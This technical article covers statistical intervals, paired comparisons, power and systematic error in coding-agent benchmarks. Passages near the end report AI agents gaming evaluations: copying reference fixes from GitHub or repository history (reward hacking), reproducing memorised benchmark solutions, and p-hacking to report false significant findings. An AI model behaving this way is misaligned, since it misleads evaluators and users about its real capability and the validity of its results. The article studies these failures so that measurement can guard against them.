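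A bootstrap must not count repeated executions as extra samples. Suppose someone executes each of model X's 40 programs three times and gets the same verdict every time. The data now have 120 rows but no new information, so the standard error should not change. Treating the rows as independent results would shrink the pooled standard error from 0.079 to 0.045. An attempt-level bootstrap that treated them as 12 samples per problem would shrink its standard error from 0.050 to 0.029.

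The problem-level bootstrap avoids this mistake if the analyst averages each sample's executions, then averages the samples on each problem, and resamples only the N problem averages. Those averages already contain the noise from both samples and executions, so redrawing the executions as well would count their noise twice, just as the two-level bootstrap does with sampling noise. For an interval on a fixed set of problems, the analyst redraws whole samples and keeps each one's executions together.

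When someone reruns the tests on the same finished programs, the problems and samples stay fixed, so only execution variance can change the score. In the worked example with five samples and one execution, the standard error from execution variance alone is √(0.01/820), or 0.35 points. Estimating this standard error from data requires at least two executions per sample.

All these calculations assume that chance affects each problem separately. The errors from an overloaded server affect every problem at once, so they don't cancel when the analyst averages over problems. If such effects vary between test sessions with variance τ², and the work is spread evenly over M sessions, the variance of the score gains a fourth term:

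$$\frac{\tau^2}{M}$$

Adding more problems doesn't reduce the error from session effects. In the worked example, session effects with a standard deviation of 2 points would raise the standard error from 3.20 to 3.77 points if all the tests ran in one session. Running one of the five samples per problem in each of five sessions would lower it to 3.32 points. Three consecutive executions in one bad session would share the same fault and make the score look more stable than it is.

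Some shared faults persist through every session. In the audit by Ding and colleagues, all six reruns of 23 patches gave a different verdict from the recorded one. Nine of these patches were for issues whose tests needed a web page that the isolated containers couldn't reach. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) applied known-correct patches to 50 SWE-bench tasks, and its own evaluation software rejected 23 of them every time. Running the reference solutions once was enough to expose the fault, and more executions would have returned the same wrong verdicts.

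## What the intervals show about a difference between two models

Judging whether one model is better than another requires an interval for the difference between their scores. Two separate intervals are a poor substitute because they don't account for both models attempting the same problems. Accounting for this usually makes the interval for the difference much narrower, but most code benchmarks are still too small to separate models with neighbouring ranks.

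### Overlapping intervals

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their intervals overlap. *XREPOTEST* (2026), a benchmark of writing unit tests in several programming languages, treats a model as distinguishable from the runner-up if their 95% intervals don't overlap. *Measuring Coverage in MNCH*, a guide to household health surveys, explains that when two 95% intervals don't overlap, a test of the difference gives a p-value below 5%. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two true scores were equal.) But the p-value can also be below 5% when the intervals overlap, so overlap doesn't show that two models are indistinguishable.

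Suppose two scores are independent and have the same standard error, s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s on either side of its score, so the intervals do not overlap only when the scores differ by more than 3.92s. But the standard error of the difference is √2 × s, so a test at the 5% level requires a difference of only 2.77s. Requiring the intervals not to overlap is therefore equivalent to testing at about the 0.6% level.

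Simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values*, a study of statistical comparisons in ecology, match this calculation. In a typical setting, the 95% intervals of two samples overlapped 99.5% of the time. Checking 84% intervals for overlap came closest to reproducing a test at the 5% significance level.

The overlap rule is even stricter than necessary when both models are tested on the same problems. If each model's pass rate has standard error s and the two models' pass rates have correlation r across problems, the standard error of the difference is s√(2(1 − r)). At r = 0.5, a gap of 1.96s is significant at the 5% level, which is half the gap required for the 95% intervals not to overlap.

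*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) gives a confidence interval for each of ten models on 280 chains of 20 successive coding requests. Claude Opus 5 completed 61.6% of chains (interval 56.2% to 66.8%), and GPT-6.1-sol completed 50.3% (43.9% to 56.5%). The intervals overlap slightly, but their widths imply that the 11.3-point difference has a standard error of about 4.2 points, even without accounting for both models attempting the same chains. The difference is 2.7 times its standard error, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. Only 14 of the 45 pairs of models have intervals that don't overlap, but the same calculation finds a significant difference in roughly 20. A paired analysis would probably find more.

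### The paired bootstrap

The paired bootstrap draws one set of problems per replicate and scores both models on it.

```
repeat B times:
    draw N problem numbers from 1..N, with replacement
    score_X = mean of X's pass rates on the drawn problems
    score_Y = mean of Y's pass rates on the same drawn problems
    replicate difference = score_X - score_Y

sort the B replicate differences
report the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles
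```

Each bootstrap replicate draws one set of problems and scores both models on it. If the set contains mostly easy problems, both scores rise and most of the effect cancels in the difference. Separate draws could give one model an easy set and the other a hard set, which could not have happened in the real comparison because both models attempted the same problems. For an average such as pass@1, resampling the N paired differences (one model's pass rate minus the other's on the same problem) gives the same result as scoring both models on a shared draw. If the problems come in groups, such as repositories, each replicate draws whole groups.

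The same bootstrap draws can also be used to compare any number of models. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* uses the same resampled case families for every method it tests. Its main procedure wrongly marked 11% of unfixed concerns as resolved, compared with 30% for a simpler one. The separate intervals were 6–16% and 27–34%, and the interval for the paired reduction was 18 to 22 points. Treating the two rates as independent would have made that interval about three times as wide.

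For an average, a formula can again replace the bootstrap. Miller writes the paired standard error as

$$\mathrm{SE}_{X-Y}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_X^2+\mathrm{SE}_Y^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_X\,\mathrm{SE}_Y}$$

Readers can't calculate the standard error of the paired difference from two published standard errors, because they also need the correlation, r. Miller therefore asks researchers to publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation alongside the scores. The gain from pairing can be large. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) analysed 40 pairs of results from a public leaderboard of language models. For the median pair, an unpaired comparison needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one to detect the same gap.

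### When only a few problems differ

In the invented data, model X scores 0.55 and model Y scores 0.475, a difference of 0.075. Treating the two scores as independent gives a standard error of √(0.121² + 0.120²) = 0.17 for the difference and an interval from −0.26 to 0.41.

The models' pass rates differ on only three problems. On problems 3, 5 and 8, X passes one more sample out of four than Y does. The paired differences are therefore 0.25 three times and 0 seven times, and their bootstrap standard error is

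$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{10}\cdot\frac{3(0.25-0.075)^2+7(0-0.075)^2}{10}}=0.036$$

The percentile interval can be calculated exactly. Each draw of one of the three differing problems raises a replicate's difference by 0.025. A replicate includes none of the three with probability 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, which is just over 2.5%, so the lower limit is 0. The upper limit is 0.15, which corresponds to six draws of differing problems.

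| Method | Result for X minus Y |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, 1.96 standard errors | −0.26 to 0.41 |
| Paired bootstrap, percentile interval | 0 to 0.15 |
| Paired formula, t multiplier of 2.26 | −0.01 to 0.16 |
| Sign test on the three differing problems | p = 0.25 |

Y never outscores X in any replicate because it doesn't beat X on any of the original ten problems. This is weak evidence that X is better, as a sign test shows. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to win any problem on which they differ, so the chance of the same model winning all three such problems would be 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. The chance would be 0.06 with five differing problems and 0.03 with six, so the sign test can't reach the 5% level with fewer than six.

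The paired standard error of 0.036 is also suspiciously small. With four samples per problem, sampling noise alone would give the difference a standard error of about 0.083, even with the ten problems held fixed. The invented results vary less than real ones usually would, which makes the bootstrap standard error too small. X's lead is smaller than 0.083, so these data are weak evidence that X is better, even on these ten problems.

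A larger benchmark doesn't help if the models still differ on only a few problems. *Semantic Voting* (Jiang, Yi and Zhu, 2026) compared ways of choosing one program from 50 candidates. In one comparison on about 378 Python problems, two methods differed by 0.79 points, with an interval from −1.85 to 0 and a bootstrap p-value of 0.051. One would expect these figures if the methods differed on exactly three problems, all in the same direction, because a resample would miss all three about 5% of the time. A sign test would again give a p-value of 0.25.

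### Wang's comparison of all pairs

Wang measured how noisy such differences are for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks. By the law of total variance, the variance of a paired difference, with one sample from each model, splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(A-B)=\mathrm{Var}(x_A-x_B)+\mathbb{E}[\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2]$$

Here x_A and x_B are the models' true pass rates on a problem, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of single samples around those rates. The data noise, on the left, is small when the same problems are hard for both models. The prediction noise, on the right, doesn't cancel, because the random errors in the two models' samples are independent.

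With one sample per problem, the total variance of the per-problem score difference was close to p(1 − p) for most pairs of similar models, where p is the pass rate. The standard error of the difference over N problems is then about √(p(1 − p)/N), the same as for a single score. As a rule of thumb, a reader can therefore check whether one model's score lies outside the other's 95% interval, instead of whether the two intervals overlap.

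Because prediction noise is usually the larger part, averaging several samples can make a comparison much more sensitive. For two typical models scoring about 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems, Wang gives these approximate figures:

| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Gap needed for p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one sample per problem | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many samples averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
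| Paired, one sample per problem | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many samples averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

Extra samples help more when comparing two models than when scoring one, because most of the variation in difficulty cancels out in a paired difference.

The balance between data noise and prediction noise depends on temperature. On CRUXEval, data noise was larger at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise was larger at 0.8, while total noise stayed about the same.

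The largest gain came in Wang's comparison of two training runs that started from the same model. On SWE-bench Verified, run B scored higher than run A throughout training. When each replicate drew issues separately for each run, A scored higher in many replicates. When both runs were scored on the same draws, B's lead was 1.7 standard errors (p ≈ 0.09). Averaging each issue's results over five consecutive checkpoints (saved versions of the model) raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors (p ≈ 0.0005).

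The standard error from data noise in this comparison was only about a sixth of that from prediction noise. Averaging five independent results should therefore roughly halve the total standard error, which agrees with the rise from 1.7 to 3.5. Training curves don't account for data noise, but that makes little difference here.

Averaging also has a drawback, because enough samples make even a trivial difference statistically significant. Wang imagines 100 true-or-false questions, each of which one model answers correctly 60% of the time and another 61%. Enough samples would show that the second model is better on average. But if each model answered every question many times and gave its most common answer, both would score 100%.

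The model with the higher average score can also be worse for the user. Suppose model A has a 10% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest. B's pass@1 is 50% and A's is 10%, but with reliable tests and enough attempts, A would eventually solve every problem and B would still solve only half. The paired bootstrap should therefore use the score that matters to the user, which may be pass@k. Wang's study also doesn't adjust for related problems, so its standard errors may be too small for benchmarks with many issues from the same repository.

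### Ranks on a leaderboard

A 2026 reanalysis of the public Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard compared 26 entries, each a model running in particular agent software, on 89 tasks. It resampled whole tasks and found that 24 of the 25 pairs with adjacent ranks were statistically indistinguishable, as were 23% of all 325 possible pairs. Scores fell only from 67% at rank 5 to 62% at rank 13. Treating the 52,104 recorded attempts as independent would have halved the width of the intervals and made the ranking look much more certain.

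One reason Terminal-Bench gives for version 3.0 is that entries had bunched into a narrow range, which might not fully reflect differences in capability. Terminal-Bench (2026) also fixed 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.1.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern among the 16 models in their LeetCode study. Their bootstrap used the same resampled problems for every model and left 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs unresolved, including those among the top three models. The count was 13 in 5 of 50 repetitions with different random seeds, so one pair was close to the boundary between resolved and unresolved.

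The replicates also gave intervals for ranks. In each replicate, the program sorts the models by score and records every model's position. The middle 95% of a model's positions form its rank interval. All but one of the intervals spanned two to four positions. Rank intervals suit a leaderboard because they show directly how far a model could move if the benchmark used different problems.

### Why "not separated" doesn't mean "equal"

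The unseparated Terminal-Bench pairs cannot all be equivalent, and many neighbouring entries must differ by amounts too small to detect with 89 tasks. The analysis separated only one adjacent pair among the 26 entries. If every other adjacent pair were truly equal, the entries would form at most two groups of equals. At most 169 pairs could then differ, with 13 entries in each group, but the analysis separated about 250.

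According to *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a common mistake is to read an interval that includes zero as showing that there is no effect. *VeriContest* found no statistically significant difference between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at writing proofs (p = 0.45), and states that this doesn't imply the models are equivalent.

To claim equivalence, an analyst has to choose a margin in advance, such as two points, and show that the difference lies within it. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against each end of the margin. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that a 90% interval for the difference lies entirely inside the margin.

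Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *The Organization of Inference*, compared two ways of running a coding agent on 40 SWE-bench Verified tasks, one that plans before it edits and one that starts work directly. With a limit of 12,000 tokens per run, the planning version's solve rate was 10 percentage points lower, with an interval from −20.4 to 0 and a p-value of 0.10. An equivalence test with a margin of ±10 points also failed, with a p-value of 0.50. The data therefore established neither a difference nor equivalence, and a large penalty for planning remained possible.

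Jiang and colleagues place three of the program-selection methods they compared in the same statistical tier because no difference between them was significant. That reason is weak, but the intervals support a more precise claim. For the two closest methods, all 18 intervals for the difference lie between −3.1 and +1.9 points, so a difference of more than about three points is unlikely in any setting tested.

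### Many comparisons at once

If 26 agents were equally good, testing all 325 pairs at the 5% level would produce about 16 false differences on average. Analysts can reduce these errors by requiring stronger evidence of a difference in each pair.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, m. Holm's method is less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/m, the next smallest with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both methods keep the chance of even one false claim at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false claims among all the claims made. It finds the largest i for which the ith smallest p-value is at most 0.05i/m, and treats that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

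Holm's method suits an announcement that one model beats another, where a single false claim matters. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for an overview of many models, where a few errors are tolerable. The Terminal-Bench reanalysis used Benjamini–Hochberg, as did *CodeTaste* (2026), which compares how well coding agents restructure existing code on 100 shared tasks.

A correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the analyst made, including any left out of the paper. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, ranks nine models on a general-knowledge test and highlights the eight adjacent pairs. It corrects for all 36 possible pairs because the ranking implies them all. After this correction, three of the eight adjacent gaps are not significant. Kotawala recommends fixing the set of comparisons before looking at any p-values.

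*VeriContest* states that its p-values are not corrected for multiple comparisons. Its comparison of GPT-5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one task has a p-value of 0.000067, which would remain significant at the 0.05 level after a Bonferroni correction for more than 700 comparisons.

On a small benchmark, correcting for multiple comparisons can make it impossible for any difference to reach significance. Rua and colleagues compared 78 pairs of models with Holm's method and note that the tests had little power on one of their two data sets, which had 10 problems. Even a model that beat another on all ten problems would have a sign-test p-value of 0.002, which is above the strictest Holm threshold for 78 pairs, 0.0006.

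Strict thresholds also require more bootstrap replicates. For 325 pairs, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.00015, or 0.000075 on each side of zero, which is less than one replicate in 10,000.

### How large a gap a benchmark can detect

Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. For 80% power at the 5% level, the true gap has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. If σ_D is the standard deviation of the paired differences and δ is the gap of interest, the number of problems needed is

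$$N=\left(\frac{2.80\,\sigma_D}{\delta}\right)^2$$

The table combines this with Wang's rule of thumb for two models that each score about 50% with one sample per problem. The last column applies a Bonferroni correction for the 45 pairs among ten models. All gaps are in percentage points.

| Problems | Smallest significant gap | True gap detected 80% of the time | Same, corrected for 45 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
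| 89 | 10.4 | 14.8 | 21.7 |
| 164 | 7.7 | 10.9 | 16.0 |
| 500 | 4.4 | 6.3 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 4.4 | 6.5 |

Detecting a true gap of two points with 80% power would take about 4,900 problems. Averaging several samples per problem lowers all these figures, especially for closely related models.

Low power also makes the significant results misleading. If one model is truly two points better on problems like HumanEval's, a single-sample comparison would be significant only about 8% of the time. Every significant gap would be at least 7.7 points, nearly four times the true difference, and the worse model would be ahead in about one in twelve of them.

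Kotawala warns about a common mistake in planning a paired comparison. A user may take the sample size that a standard calculator gives for an unpaired comparison and multiply it by 1 − r, but with some calculators the result is only half the number of problems needed. For scores of 65% and 60% with a correlation of r = 0.3, it gives 515 problems instead of 1,028.

### When two methods disagree

Zhang and colleagues report a result that is significant by one method and not by another. With a limit of 24,000 tokens per run, an agent whose planner couldn't see the issue had a solve rate 8.3 points lower than one that started directly. The bootstrap interval for this difference over the 40 tasks ran from −15.8 to −0.8, which excludes zero, but a sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.056. This test repeatedly reverses the signs of the per-task differences at random and counts how often their average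 is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Two differences between the methods explain most of the disagreement. The bootstrap measures how the task differences vary around their observed average, while the sign-flip test measures how they vary around zero, which gives a slightly larger spread. The sign-flip test also counts outcomes exactly as extreme as the observed one, and with only 240 runs of each kind, such ties are fairly common. In a rough calculation, the p-value is 0.03 with the bootstrap's spread, 0.04 with the sign-flip test's spread, and 0.05 when ties are also counted.

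Wang shows that the bootstrap and the sign test give nearly the same answer when many problems differ and the lead is small. If model A does better on W_A problems and model B on W_B, both come down to comparing the following ratio with a normal distribution:

$$\frac{W_A-W_B}{\sqrt{W_A+W_B}}$$

When the two models differ on only a few problems, these methods' p-values diverge. For models X and Y, the p-value is 0.04 with the bootstrap's own standard error, 0.08 with this ratio, and 0.25 with the exact sign test.

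Large benchmarks can also give borderline results. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 multiple-choice questions. An approximate test gave a p-value of 0.049 and an exact one gave 0.054, while the paired bootstrap interval included zero. Detecting a gap of that size with 80% power would take about twice as many questions.

An analyst can require two methods to agree before reporting a difference. *Think Before You Code* (2026), which studies how prompting affects the safety of generated code, counts a difference only if its Holm-corrected p-value is below 0.05 and its paired bootstrap interval excludes zero. Of 288 comparisons, 258 met both conditions. Choosing a single test in advance also works, but choosing one after seeing the results makes false claims more likely. Zhang and colleagues describe their result as sensitive to the choice of method, which is more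 accurate than calling it significant or not significant.

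## Errors that resampling cannot reveal

Resampling reuses the recorded passes and failures, so it can reproduce only the variation among them. A fault that affects every recorded result also affects every replicate. It makes the score wrong and shifts the interval with it, but the interval does not widen to account for the error.

Suppose the tests for problem 9 in the invented data reject correct programs, and every program that model X writes for that problem is correct. X's score should be 0.65 instead of 0.55, but problem 9 counts as 0 in every replicate. With 400 samples per problem and the same mix of results, the attempt-level interval would be narrow, from 0.54 to 0.56, but would exclude the correct score.

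If a fault shifts the score by b and the standard error is s, a 95% interval contains the true score with probability

$$\Phi\left(1.96-\frac{b}{s}\right)-\Phi\left(-1.96-\frac{b}{s}\right)$$

with Φ as in the formula for the BCa interval. For a model that scores about 50% with one sample per problem, a shift of 5 points reduces coverage to 83% with 100 problems, 48% with 400 and 2% with 1,600. Coverage gets worse on a larger benchmark because the interval narrows while the shift stays the same.

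### Memory, time and agent programs

The computer that runs an agent can cause such a shift. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings, with the same tasks and agent program. At the strictest setting, the system shut down any container that exceeded the resources listed for its task. The model scored 6 points higher at the loosest setting, which had no resource limit, than at the strictest (p < 0.01).

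Raising the resource limit to three times the listed amount cut infrastructure failures from 5.8% to 2.1% but hardly changed the score (p = 0.40), because most of the attempts that had hit these failures would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut these failures by only another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost 4 points. The agent could now install large software packages and run tests that need a lot of memory, so the benchmark had become easier as well as more reliable.

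The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. With ten samples for each of 227 problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Bootstrapping the results from any one setting gives no information about scores in the others.

The agent program, which gives a model its tools and controls what it sees and when it stops, can matter more. In the reanalysis of the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard, scores for Claude Opus 4.5 spanned 15 points across four agent programs, and scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 differed by 22 points between two. Scores for Gemini 3 Pro spanned only 4 points across four programs.

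Speed explains much of the score gap between agent programs for some models. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's Codex program with Terminus 2, a basic agent program from the makers of Terminal-Bench. GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points higher in Codex, but extending the time limit to 32 times its usual length shrank the gap to 5 points. For GPT-5.4, the longer limit closed most of a 20-point gap.

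The choice of program can also reverse the order of two models. On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-5.5 leads Claude 5 Fable by 0.3 points when each runs in its own developer's program, but trails it by 2.2 points when both run in Terminus 2. Both gaps could be noise, but changing the program moves GPT-5.5's score by 5.2 points, more than twice the margin printed beside the score.

Other researchers have found smaller effects. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured differences of 0 to 8 points between agent programs running the same model, and only the largest had a paired bootstrap interval that excluded zero. The effects seem to be largest when a limit is tight. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, gave a model little time and only 20,480 tokens of context. Shortening old tool results and responding to stalled work raised the number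 of tasks solved completely from 43 to 72 of 169.

### Faulty tasks

A task whose tests reject correct solutions looks like a very hard task in the recorded results. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and some tasks had more than one. In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. In 12, something outside the task, such as a software package or web page, had changed since release. Eight had unsuitable resources or environments.

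They then ran 19 agents on both the original and the repaired benchmark. On a task called polyglot-c-py, correcting the tests raised the average pass rate from 5% to 80%. That task and four others accounted for 63% of the total change in pass rates. Some repairs lowered scores. On overfull-hbox, the pass rate fell from 53% to 37%, because a broken environment had left the original tests with nothing to check outputs against, so they accepted wrong ones. Over all 89 tasks, the repairs added about 4 points to the average score. The largest gain was 12 points, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

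More samples don't expose flawed tests or problem descriptions. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%), which is 16% of the whole benchmark. With 64 runs, an attempt-level interval would be very narrow, and repeated failures on a flawed problem would look like firm evidence that o3 couldn't solve it. Because the engineers reviewed only problems that were difficult for o3, flaws may be much rarer among the other 362.

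### Published solutions

A model can also score well because its training data included the benchmark's solutions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tests for this in four base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants. After each model answered a question, the researchers let it keep writing. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out 96% of HumanEval's problems together with their reference solutions, none of which were in its input. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figure was 9%.

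ERNIE scored 100% on HumanEval, so a bootstrap interval for that score would have zero width. Counting the leaked problems as failures reduces the score to 3.7%. Across 20 benchmarks, the same adjustment lowers ERNIE's average from 85.2% to 68.6% and its rank among the four models from first to last.

The adjusted score is probably too low, because a model may be able to solve a problem without the answer it has memorised. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) suggests how often this happens, although it examined a different kind of leak. It found that a leading model had copied the reference solution from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them, about two thirds.

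### Reporting the best of several runs

A lab that evaluates a model ten times and publishes only the best run will usually overstate its score. The best of ten runs is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues typically found a standard deviation of 1.5 points between agent runs, which would put the best run about 2.3 points above the mean.

If a team runs a model ten times on the same problems and publishes only the best run, an interval of 1.96 run-to-run standard deviations on either side of that score can miss the model's true score on those problems. It contains the true score only if none of the ten runs scored more than 1.96 standard deviations too high, which has a probability of 0.975¹⁰, or 78%. When the interval misses, it is nearly always too high. Bootstrapping the published run can't correct this because it uses no data from the other nine.

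Choosing among analyses has a similar effect. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) measured this outside benchmarking by letting AI agents choose how to analyse simulated data with no real effect. The agents reported a significant result in 97 of 99 data sets, compared with about five expected from a valid 5% test. Replaying the agents' selection process many times and correcting for it brought the false-positive rate back to 5.1%. A similar correction for a benchmark score would need the results of every run, or at least a full account of how the lab chose the one it published.

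Pass@k measures performance when the user keeps the best of several programs, which is different from keeping the best of several scores. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) finds that a few attempts are enough to choose a program, but that ranking combinations of agent and model takes tens of runs.

### When shared errors cancel

Errors that affect all models equally matter less in a comparison. If a fault shifts the scores of models A and B by b_A and b_B, the recorded difference is the true difference plus b_A − b_B, so equal shifts cancel. The Terminal-Bench repairs partly support this. Scores rose by up to 12 points, but the old and new rankings had a correlation of 0.958 (interval 0.881 to 0.979, from resampling tasks), and no agent moved more than three places.

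However, a high rank correlation across a wide range of agents can hide large changes in particular comparisons. After 28 tasks were repaired, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained 12 points and three places, while the two weakest agents lost accuracy. Buchanan and colleagues note that 19 of the repaired tasks were hard, so the repairs did little for agents that rarely solve hard tasks. Even a fault that affects every model can shrink the gap between two of them. If a tenth of the tasks are impossible for every model, a 10-point lead on the rest becomes a 9-point lead overall.

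Tests that accept wrong solutions can favour one agent over another. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stricter tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to patches from 30 leading agents. Scores fell by 14.56 points on average, but the leader lost 16.6 points and the runner-up 12.0, which turned the leader's 1.4-point lead into a 3.2-point deficit. On 53 problems the new tests depended on details of the reference solution, and Yu and colleagues had to correct them. If those problems are left out instead, the average drop is still 11.22 points.

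Memory limits also affect models differently. On one Terminal-Bench task, some models first install large data-analysis packages, while others write the calculation using Python's standard library. Anthropic found that under a tight limit, the installation runs out of memory before the agent writes any of its solution. The limit therefore penalises only the models that install the packages.

Leaked solutions can inflate the apparent progress from one model to the next. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain tested agents on SWE-bench Multilingual with and without access to the web and the repository's history, where they could find the published fixes. At their highest effort settings, Claude Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with access and 6.0 points without it. A paired bootstrap of the results with access would have put its interval around 14.8, because pairing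 removes only what the two models have in common.

### Finding and reducing these errors

Matched settings remove some of these differences. Both models need the same task version, time limit, memory and network access, and the same agent program if the claim is about the models alone. Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher limit at which the system stops the container. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it found that three times the listed resources was a reasonable limit. Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to set resources for version 4.0, and now gives every task eight hours, which leading models rarely or never use up.

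Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points until the settings are known to match. An analyst can widen the interval to allow for unmatched settings. If a 5-point lead has an interval of 2 to 8, and unmatched settings could account for up to 3 points in either direction, the wider range is −1 to 11.

Even when both models run at the same setting, that setting may suit one model better. Running the comparison at two or more settings shows whether the lead depends on the setting.

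Repeating a run on different days and machines reveals some errors that resampling misses, because they appear as variation between runs. Anthropic's engineers noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, though they didn't measure the effect. To detect such an effect, an analyst has to compare average scores between sessions.

In benchmarks of program speed, whether a task is usable can depend on the machine. Chen and Sun (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, re-timed the reference solutions on several types of machine. The solutions met their benchmark's own validity rules every time on 411 of 498 tasks in SWE-fficiency, 39 of 102 in GSO and 11 of 140 in SWE-Perf.

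Running a benchmark repeatedly doesn't correct faulty tests, which need an audit. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro, which took 23 engineers 404 hours. A second engineer checked each revised instruction by solving the task from the text alone, without seeing the reference solution. The team also confirmed that the reference solution passed and an empty patch failed on every remaining task.

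AI tools can reduce the work of an audit but still need human review. The AI-assisted process that Buchanan and colleagues used flagged 71% of the tasks they eventually repaired, but only 57% of its flags were on those tasks. An audit should cover passed attempts as well as failed ones. Reviewing only failed attempts mostly uncovers faults that make scores too low, such as those OpenAI found, and misses wrong solutions that pass, such as those Yu and colleagues found.

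Problems published after a model's training ends guard against leaked solutions, but a benchmark must keep adding them as new models are trained. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) notes that the latest release of LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built for this purpose, stops at April 2025, so it has no clean problems for models trained on later data.

New problems may also differ in difficulty from older ones. *EvoOtter* (2026) presents a tool that writes tests to reproduce reported bugs. One version succeeded on 48.1% of 162 cases from before its language model's release and 54.6% of 227 later ones, whereas memorisation would produce a higher score on the earlier cases. The later cases may have been easier, but the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors, so it could also be chance.

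Modifying familiar tasks is another option. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares scores on 89 coding tasks with scores on versions that have slightly different requirements or starting code. Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from 75.8% to 62.5%. Some of each drop could come from the modified tasks being harder. Testing a model whose training ended before the original tasks appeared would help to separate this effect from memorisation, since that model couldn't have memorised the solutions.
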